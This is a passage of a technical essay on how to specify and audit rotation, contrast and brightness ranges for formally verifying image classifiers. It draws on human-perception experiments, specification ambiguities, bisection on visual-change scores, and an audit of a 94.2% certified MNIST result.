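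Ordinary classifiers can fail at rotations well within the range people tolerate. When Engstrom and colleagues searched for the worst combination of a rotation of up to 30 degrees and a small shift, a standard network's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76% to 31%. In two of Jolicoeur's three experiments, people made no more errors at 60 degrees in either direction than with upright objects. The network was tested on the worst of 775 settings, while people saw one setting at a time, so the true gap is smaller than it appears here.

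Newer models can often interpret a rotated picture without being able to judge the rotation itself. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), nine open models detected an object's rotation 84.2% of the time. But they scored only 37.1% when asked whether the rotation passed a 90-degree threshold. Guessing would score 33.3%, and people scored 93.3%. Proprietary models did better but showed the same pattern. A model with this weakness would be a poor choice for checking whether incoming pictures stay within a rotation range.

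Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, asked nine small open models what a string of characters would read as after a half turn. Six of the models read at least 93% of the strings correctly when shown them either way up, but no model predicted more than about 6% of the rotated readings when shown only the original. An engineer who wants a model's help finding label changes should therefore rotate the picture and ask the model what it shows. Larger models may predict the result better, but rotating the picture takes almost no effort.

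### What this means for 30 degrees

People can name most objects and most single characters rotated by 60 degrees, twice the conventional limit of ±30 degrees, with few extra errors, and they can usually name them upside down too. A proof over ±30 degrees is therefore unlikely to require wrong labels for rotated photographs of ordinary objects. These experiments give no reason to avoid a range of ±60 degrees if the operating conditions require it, but the actual pictures still need to be checked.

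For characters and symbols, the limit depends on the other labels in the task. A task with both p and d can allow rotations of ±30 degrees, since people probably start reading one letter as the other somewhere near 90 degrees. That range is too wide for a task with both "square" and "diamond". Most people see a square turned by 45 degrees as a diamond, so the halfway rule puts the limit at ±22.5 degrees, as it does for arrows 45 degrees apart.

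Handwritten digits fall between these cases. A 6 or a 9 is no problem when rotated by 30 degrees, but a 7 that resembles a 1 at 25 degrees might be. People also write with different slants, so with a range of ±30 degrees, a digit that already leans by 15 degrees can end up at 45. People usually argue about upside-down 6s, and may have overlooked the digits most likely to be misread within ±30 degrees.

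### An experiment with handwritten digits

None of these experiments measured the angle at which people start to read a handwritten digit as a different one. The test with p and d is a good starting point. In the version that Harris, Jenkin and Herpers (2022), in *Long-duration head down bed rest as an analog of microgravity*, used, people saw the letter at 24 angles, 15 degrees apart, seven times each against each of four backgrounds. The researchers then fitted this curve to the share of "p" answers:

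0.5·(1 - tanh((x - x₀)/t)·tanh((x - x₁)/t)).

Here x is the letter's angle, x₀ and x₁ are the two switches, and t describes how gradual they are. A range should end well before a switch, because half the answers at a switch are wrong. The curve reaches 95% about 1.5t inside each switch. If t were 10 degrees, a switch at 90 degrees would give a limit of about 75 degrees.

For digits, raters should be able to choose any of the ten digits or "cannot tell", with no time limit. No rater should see the same written digit twice, since they might remember it from an easier angle. Raters also need to know what is guaranteed about the system's inputs. If the scanner never tilts a page by more than 30 degrees, they should be told so, and the experiment should leave out upside-down digits, because otherwise raters may wonder whether a clear 9 is a 6.

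Showing 300 examples of each digit at 0, ±15, ±30 and ±45 degrees, with five raters per picture, would require 105,000 answers. At 2 seconds each, that is about 58 hours of work, shared among at least 35 people. Shen and colleagues collected slightly more answers for photometric changes. A team interested only in rotations within ±30 degrees could leave out the ±45 degree pictures.

The analysis should treat clockwise and anticlockwise turns separately. A 7 might stay recognizable when turned up to 45 degrees clockwise but only up to 15 degrees anticlockwise, and a verifier can handle that asymmetric range as easily as a symmetric one.

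## Writing the range down and checking a claim

Suppose a specification lets a 7 turn up to 45 degrees clockwise and 15 anticlockwise. An engineer who writes this range as "-15 to +45" must also state which direction is positive. In the usual rotation formula, a positive angle turns a picture anticlockwise if the vertical axis points up, and clockwise if it points down, as row numbers do in most image files. Two engineers who both write "-15 to +45" may therefore verify opposite ranges, and one of them would require the label 7 at angles where readers may see a 1.

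The author of a specification has to fix at least ten such details:

| Detail | Common choices | Example of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of a positive angle | Clockwise or anticlockwise | An uneven range covers the wrong side |
| Units | Degrees or radians; percentages or factors | "2" can mean 2% larger or twice as large |
| Pixel scale | 0 to 1, or 0 to 255 | A shift of 0.01 is 2.55 levels out of 255, or a hundredth of a level |
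| Value that contrast leaves alone | Black or mid-grey | A factor of 0.9 turns 0.2 into 0.18 or 0.23 |
| Clipping | After every step, or once at the end | Doubling 0.8 and subtracting 0.5 gives 0.5 or 1 |
| Centre of rotation | True centre, or half a pixel away | The picture moves by about 0.37 pixels at 30° |
| Border fill | Black, or repeated border pixels | Certified accuracy of 34% or 42% in the camera-turn test by Durand and colleagues |
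| Interpolation | Bilinear or nearest pixel | An edge pixel becomes 0.87 or 1 after the same 5° turn |
| Order of changes | Rotation before or after contrast | A faint stroke breaks or survives |
| Resizing | Before or after the change | A 2° camera roll tilts horizontal lines by 1.5° |

Published papers leave some of these details unspecified. Cohen and colleagues give a scaling range of [-2, 2] without units. They almost certainly mean a size change of up to 2%, but their formula divides coordinates by the scale factor itself. Read literally, the range would include 0, which would make the formula divide by zero, and -1, which would turn the picture upside down. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* avoids the problem by dividing by 1 + λ, so that λ = 0.02 means 2% larger.

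Cohen and colleagues also write the centre of a picture n pixels wide as n/2. For 28 pixels that gives 14, while the true centre is 13.5 if pixel numbers start at 0 and 14.5 if they start at 1. Their code may well use the right centre, but someone using the formula would verify a slightly different set, in which a pixel on a sharp edge could differ by up to 0.37.

The name of a transformation can also be misleading. *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025) defines a "brightening attack" that leaves dark pixels unchanged and lets each pixel above a threshold independently take any value from 0 to 255δ, where δ is a constant. With δ = 0.1, a white pixel would have to fall to 25.5 or lower, so the set as printed darkens every bright stroke and does not contain the original image.

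Resizing causes a less obvious error. For a steering network, *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* crops road pictures to 280 by 640 pixels, resizes them to 66 by 200, and then rotates them by up to 2 degrees. Because the resizing shrinks heights more than widths, a camera roll of 2 degrees would tilt horizontal lines in the final picture by about 1.5 degrees and vertical ones by about 2.7, whereas the certified rotation tilts both by 2. The crop also removes the top 200 rows, so the certified rotation turns about a point 100 rows below the middle of the camera's view, which adds a sideways shift of about 1.1 pixels in the final picture. The proof is correct for the images it covers, but except for the unrotated picture, none of them exactly matches what a rolling camera would produce.

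The most reliable way to record a range is to store the transformation's code with the test images and the limits. Cohen and colleagues put the transformation into the network as an extra first layer, so the angle is the only remaining input and the specification is a single interval. The verification competition has adopted a stricter file format, VNN-LIB 2.0, which has a formal grammar, typed values and support for nonlinear operations. However, checking that a file follows its format doesn't reveal whether its author meant degrees or radians, whatever the format.

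The record should also include software versions. Ladner and colleagues check every counterexample with one fixed version of the program that runs the networks, because the order of additions can flip a result very close to the boundary. If a counterexample violates the output condition only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the judges still award points to the tool that found it, but do not use it to penalise another tool's proof. A proof usually concerns the network in exact arithmetic, but *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that the rounded version in use can behave differently.

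### Equal settings, unequal changes

Even when a parameter is fully specified, the same value can affect two pictures differently. Suppose a camera doubles all its pixel values. In a dark picture, an object at 0.2 against a background at 0.1 moves to 0.4 against 0.2, so the difference doubles and the object is easier to see. In a bright picture, an object at 0.8 against a background at 0.6 disappears, because both values clip to 1.

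A single brightness range for a whole dataset is therefore too wide for some pictures and too narrow for others. Hu and colleagues add that one parameter's effect can depend on the values of the others. This is why they set their limits as visual-change scores.

Neither they nor Shen and colleagues had to convert such a limit back into a parameter range, because they could test networks on randomly altered pictures and select the pictures by score. A verifier, however, needs an interval of parameter values.

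### From a visual-change threshold to an interval

Bisection can find the interval for one picture and one parameter. It starts with one setting that scores below the threshold and one that scores above it. Each step scores the setting halfway between them and replaces the end whose score is on the same side of the threshold as the new score.

Take the threshold of 0.77 that Hu and colleagues found for contrast on ImageNet, and a picture with a single pattern whose variance is 63 times the eyesight noise in their formula. If a share g of the contrast remains, the score is

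Δv = 1 - log₂(1 + 63g²)/6.

The search runs between g = 1, where the score is 0, and g = 0, where it is 1:

| Contrast kept | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 | Allowed |
| 0.25 | 0.62 | Allowed |
| 0.125 | 0.84 | Too much |
| 0.1875 | 0.72 | Allowed |
| 0.156 | 0.78 | Too much |
| 0.172 | 0.75 | Allowed |

After six steps the limit lies between 0.156 and 0.172. The engineer should use the allowed end, 0.172, as the lower bound, so the contrast range for this picture runs from 0.172 to 1. Further steps bring the limit to about 0.16, which extends the range slightly. For a fainter picture, with a variance 7 times the noise, the same threshold gives a limit of about 0.30. The specification then has a separate contrast range for each picture, just as the runway pictures needed separate roll ranges.

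Bisection relies on the score rising steadily as the setting moves away from the original, but it does not always do so. A hue shift of 360 degrees restores the original colours, so the score returns to zero. The score can also fail to rise when contrast increases. *Subjective and Objective Quality Assessment of Image* (2014) explains that a linear increase in contrast without distortion raises the fidelity measure above 1, so the visual-change score stays at zero.

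Suppose the left half of a picture has values between 0 and 0.33, the right half has values between 0.67 and 1, and each half has a variance of 7 times the noise. Multiplying all values by 1.5 turns the right half white and adds some contrast to the left, for an overall score of 0.32. Multiplying by 3 also turns the right half white but triples the contrast on the left, which makes up for the entire loss and returns the score to zero. With a threshold of 0.25, someone who scored only the end of the range would allow every factor up to 3, including 1.5, whose score is over the threshold.

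To guard against this, the engineer can score a few hundred settings, moving outward from the original, and end the interval just before the first one that exceeds the threshold. This fixes the search, but the score is still flawed because it is zero for a picture that is half blank. Relabelling would catch such a picture if the label depends on the blank right half.

### The corners of a combined range

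When a specification allows several changes at once, each range can be harmless alone, but the changes together can erase part of the picture. Suppose a specification allows rotations of up to 5 degrees, contrast factors down to 0.5, and brightness shifts down to -0.15. Suppose also that the picture contains a faint horizontal stroke, one pixel thick, with a value of 0.5 on black. Where the tilted stroke passes midway between two rows of pixels, interpolation gives each row about half the stroke's value.

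| Changes applied | Pixel value at that point |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| Brightness | 0.35 |
| Rotation | 0.25 |
| Contrast | 0.25 |
| Rotation and contrast | 0.125 |
| Rotation and brightness | 0.10 |
| Contrast and brightness | 0.10 |
| All three | 0 |

The stroke stays unbroken under each change alone and under any two together. All three together break it, leaving gaps about two pixels long roughly every eleven pixels. A gap at the top of a 9 could make it look like a 4. Raters who checked the three ranges separately, or two at a time, would never see this image.

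Whether the gaps appear depends on the order of the changes. If contrast and brightness come first, the stroke drops to 0.10. The rotation then halves it to 0.05, so nothing reaches zero. For a tilting camera with a badly set exposure, rotation comes first, because the scene tilts before the sensor records it.

The worst corner depends on the picture. Darkening can obscure white strokes on black, while brightening can obscure black strokes on white paper that is already close to clipping. Most combined ranges in the literature are too small to do this. With the 5% contrast change and 0.01 brightness shift that often accompany a 5-degree rotation, the same pixel would stay at about 0.23. Ranges derived from real lamps and cameras can be much wider, so the relabelling check needs its own samples from the corners. It can skip corners that the operating conditions rule out, but then the specification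 must exclude them too.

### A wrong range or a loose proof

A failed proof doesn't always mean the range should be narrowed. The network may have made an error, the correct answer may have changed, or the verifier may have included images that no parameter setting produces.

Two neighbouring pixels, ten pixels from the centre, illustrate the last of these. As the picture turns by about 6 degrees, the tip of a white stroke moves from the first pixel to the second. The first falls from 1 to 0 while the second rises from 0 to 1, so their sum stays close to 1. If a verifier keeps only a separate interval for each pixel, both intervals run from 0 to 1. Its enclosure then includes a picture in which both pixels are black and the tip is missing, and another in which both are white. Splitting the range removes most of these pictures. For a 1-degree piece, the enclosure allows sums only from about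 0.83 to 1.17, and for a quarter-degree piece, from about 0.96 to 1.04.

Finer splitting raised Cohen and colleagues' result from 86% to 98% on the same digits, so nothing was wrong with the range in the 12 extra cases, at least for the network.

Splitting the range into smaller pieces does not always make a proof succeed. On colour photographs and a network without special training, the FGV verifier, which uses plain intervals, certified 6% of images with pieces of 0.002 degrees, 19% with pieces of 0.0002 degrees, and 23% with pieces of 0.00002 degrees. Pieces of 0.000002 degrees took ten times as long and still gave 23%. In exact arithmetic, small enough pieces should eventually allow the verifier to certify every image that the network classifies correctly with some margin, so rounding may have caused the plateau.

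A verifier can also split the problem inside the network. Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero, and treating the two cases separately gives tighter bounds. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) speeds up the search for how many such splits a proof needs. Because bounds usually improve with each split, the method skips ahead instead of trying every number of splits in turn, which cuts average verification time by 17 to 30%. The paper's "verdict boundary" is the number of splits at which the verifier goes from failing to finding a proof, not the largest range that a network can withstand.

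To find out which problem they have, engineers can first search the range for a setting at which the network gives a different answer. If they find one, people should look at the image it produces. If people still read the original label, the network is wrong; otherwise, the range is wrong. If the search finds nothing, engineers should try splitting the range into smaller pieces or using a tighter verifier before they change the range, because narrowing it until the proof succeeds bases the requirement on what the verifier can prove.

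Published comparisons rarely separate these causes. The 2019 method certified 34% of digits under combined scaling, 5-degree rotation, contrast and brightness changes, and *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* reports 92.6% over the same range. The range therefore did not keep the first figure low. But the later result comes from a different network, a different verifier and 10,000 images instead of 100, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from tighter proofs.

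### The largest range proved for each image

A verdict at ±30 degrees treats an image that fails at 29 degrees like one that fails at 2. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2022), in *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, instead look for the largest range they can prove for each image, for changes in brightness, contrast, hue, saturation and lightness. Their tool, VeeP, starts at the original picture and proves one piece of the range after another, using earlier successes and failures to choose the size of the next piece. A larger piece covers more ground but can take exponentially longer, so they model the progress per second for a piece of size δ as

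α·δ·exp(-βδ).

This is greatest at δ = 1/β. VeeP re-estimates α and β as it runs, and chooses the fastest piece that it predicts the verifier will prove.

With a limit of 90 minutes per range, VeeP proved on average at least 96% of the largest provable range in 29 minutes. Cutting the range into equal pieces reached 73% in 62 minutes. VeeP stops when it reaches a target or when it cannot verify even a piece of the smallest permitted size. It treats the second case as an error by the network, which can be wrong if the verifier is imprecise. The network may also classify inputs correctly again further out, since errors can be scattered. VeeP extends a range in one direction only, so a similar search for rotation would have to run once clockwise and once anticlockwise.

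Bisection is a riskier way to find the maximum. Fischer and colleagues use it to find the largest provable pixel change but call the result a best effort, because their verifier can fail on a small set and succeed on a larger one that contains it.

Maximum ranges are more informative than a single pass rate, provided the report lists them all. Suppose the largest proved rotations for five digits are 12, 25, 31, 40 and 58 degrees. The average is 33, but two of the five digits fail at 30. A reader who needs 10 degrees can see from the full list that all five pass, and one who needs 40 can see that only two do.

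The required range still has to come from the operating conditions, and the upper limit from how far an image can be rotated before people misread it. If a scanner tilts pages by up to 10 degrees and people read a particular image of a 6 correctly up to 75 degrees, a proved maximum of 40 degrees is ample. A proved maximum of 120 degrees for the same image would be a fault, because the classifier would still label it a 6 at angles where people no longer do.

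### An audit of 94.2% at ±30 degrees

*Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* reports a certified accuracy of 94.2% on MNIST for rotations of up to 30 degrees. This is one of the best results on this test for a full set of images, and the paper documents it better than most.

For 9,420 of the 10,000 test images, the verifier proved that one network gives the dataset's label at every angle in the range. The rotation turns the image about its true centre, uses bilinear interpolation and fills empty corners with black, and nothing else about the image changes. The proof splits the range into 240 intervals of a quarter of a degree each. The network was trained on rotated digits with a method that rewards provable answers over the same range, so the figure does not apply to other digit classifiers.

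Because they used the whole test set, the margin of error for new digits of the same kind is about half a percentage point, compared with about seven points for the earlier 86% on 100 images. On colour photographs, their network scored 65% on the first 100 images and 63.2% on all 10,000.

However, the proof rotates the digits after MNIST's preparation has scaled each one to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, whereas a page in a scanner tilts before the scaling. A thin 1 that is 20 pixels tall is only about 17 pixels tall after a rotation of 30 degrees, so the preparation would then enlarge it by about 15%. The proof doesn't cover the enlarged image. At a tilt of 5 degrees, the difference is less than half a percent and hardly matters.

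That leaves 580 images without a proof. Cohen and colleagues measured the same network's ordinary accuracy as 99.17%, so it gets 83 of them wrong before any rotation. Neither paper reports how many of the other 497 have a real counterexample and how many are undecided. Cohen and colleagues certified 94.3% with their own, tighter method, but they chose the size of their pieces so that the two results would match. The similar percentages therefore don't show that little more is provable. Their run took 0.17 seconds per image, or less than half an hour for the whole test set, so trying smaller pieces would not take long.

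The 30-degree limit is a convention. The paper takes the range from Balunović and colleagues so that results can be compared, and it probably goes back to the limit that Engstrom and colleagues chose for visual similarity. None of these researchers measured how far digits tilt in use or asked readers about digits at the ends of the range. That is acceptable for comparing two verifiers. Someone whose scanner tilts pages by 5 degrees can also use the result, since that tilt is well within the range the proof covers. But the lack of a check with readers is a serious gap in a claim that the network reads digits correctly at 30 degrees.

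Results for each digit would show how the unproved images are distributed. The smallest class in the test set is 5, with 892 images. If all 580 unproved images were 5s, only 35% of that class would have a proof, and the overall figure would still be 94.2%. If half of the unproved images were 7s and the rest were other digits, 72% of 7s and about 97% of all other digits would have proofs.

Settling the matter would take four figures for each digit and direction of rotation: the numbers of images proved, refuted and undecided, and the share of images that readers still give the original label. A high proved share is not reassuring without the readers' figure. Suppose the verifier proved 95% of the 1,028 sevens, and readers no longer saw a 7 in 10% of them at 30 degrees anticlockwise. Then for at least 5% of the sevens, or about 51 images, the verifier would have proved that the network gives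 the wrong answer at that angle.
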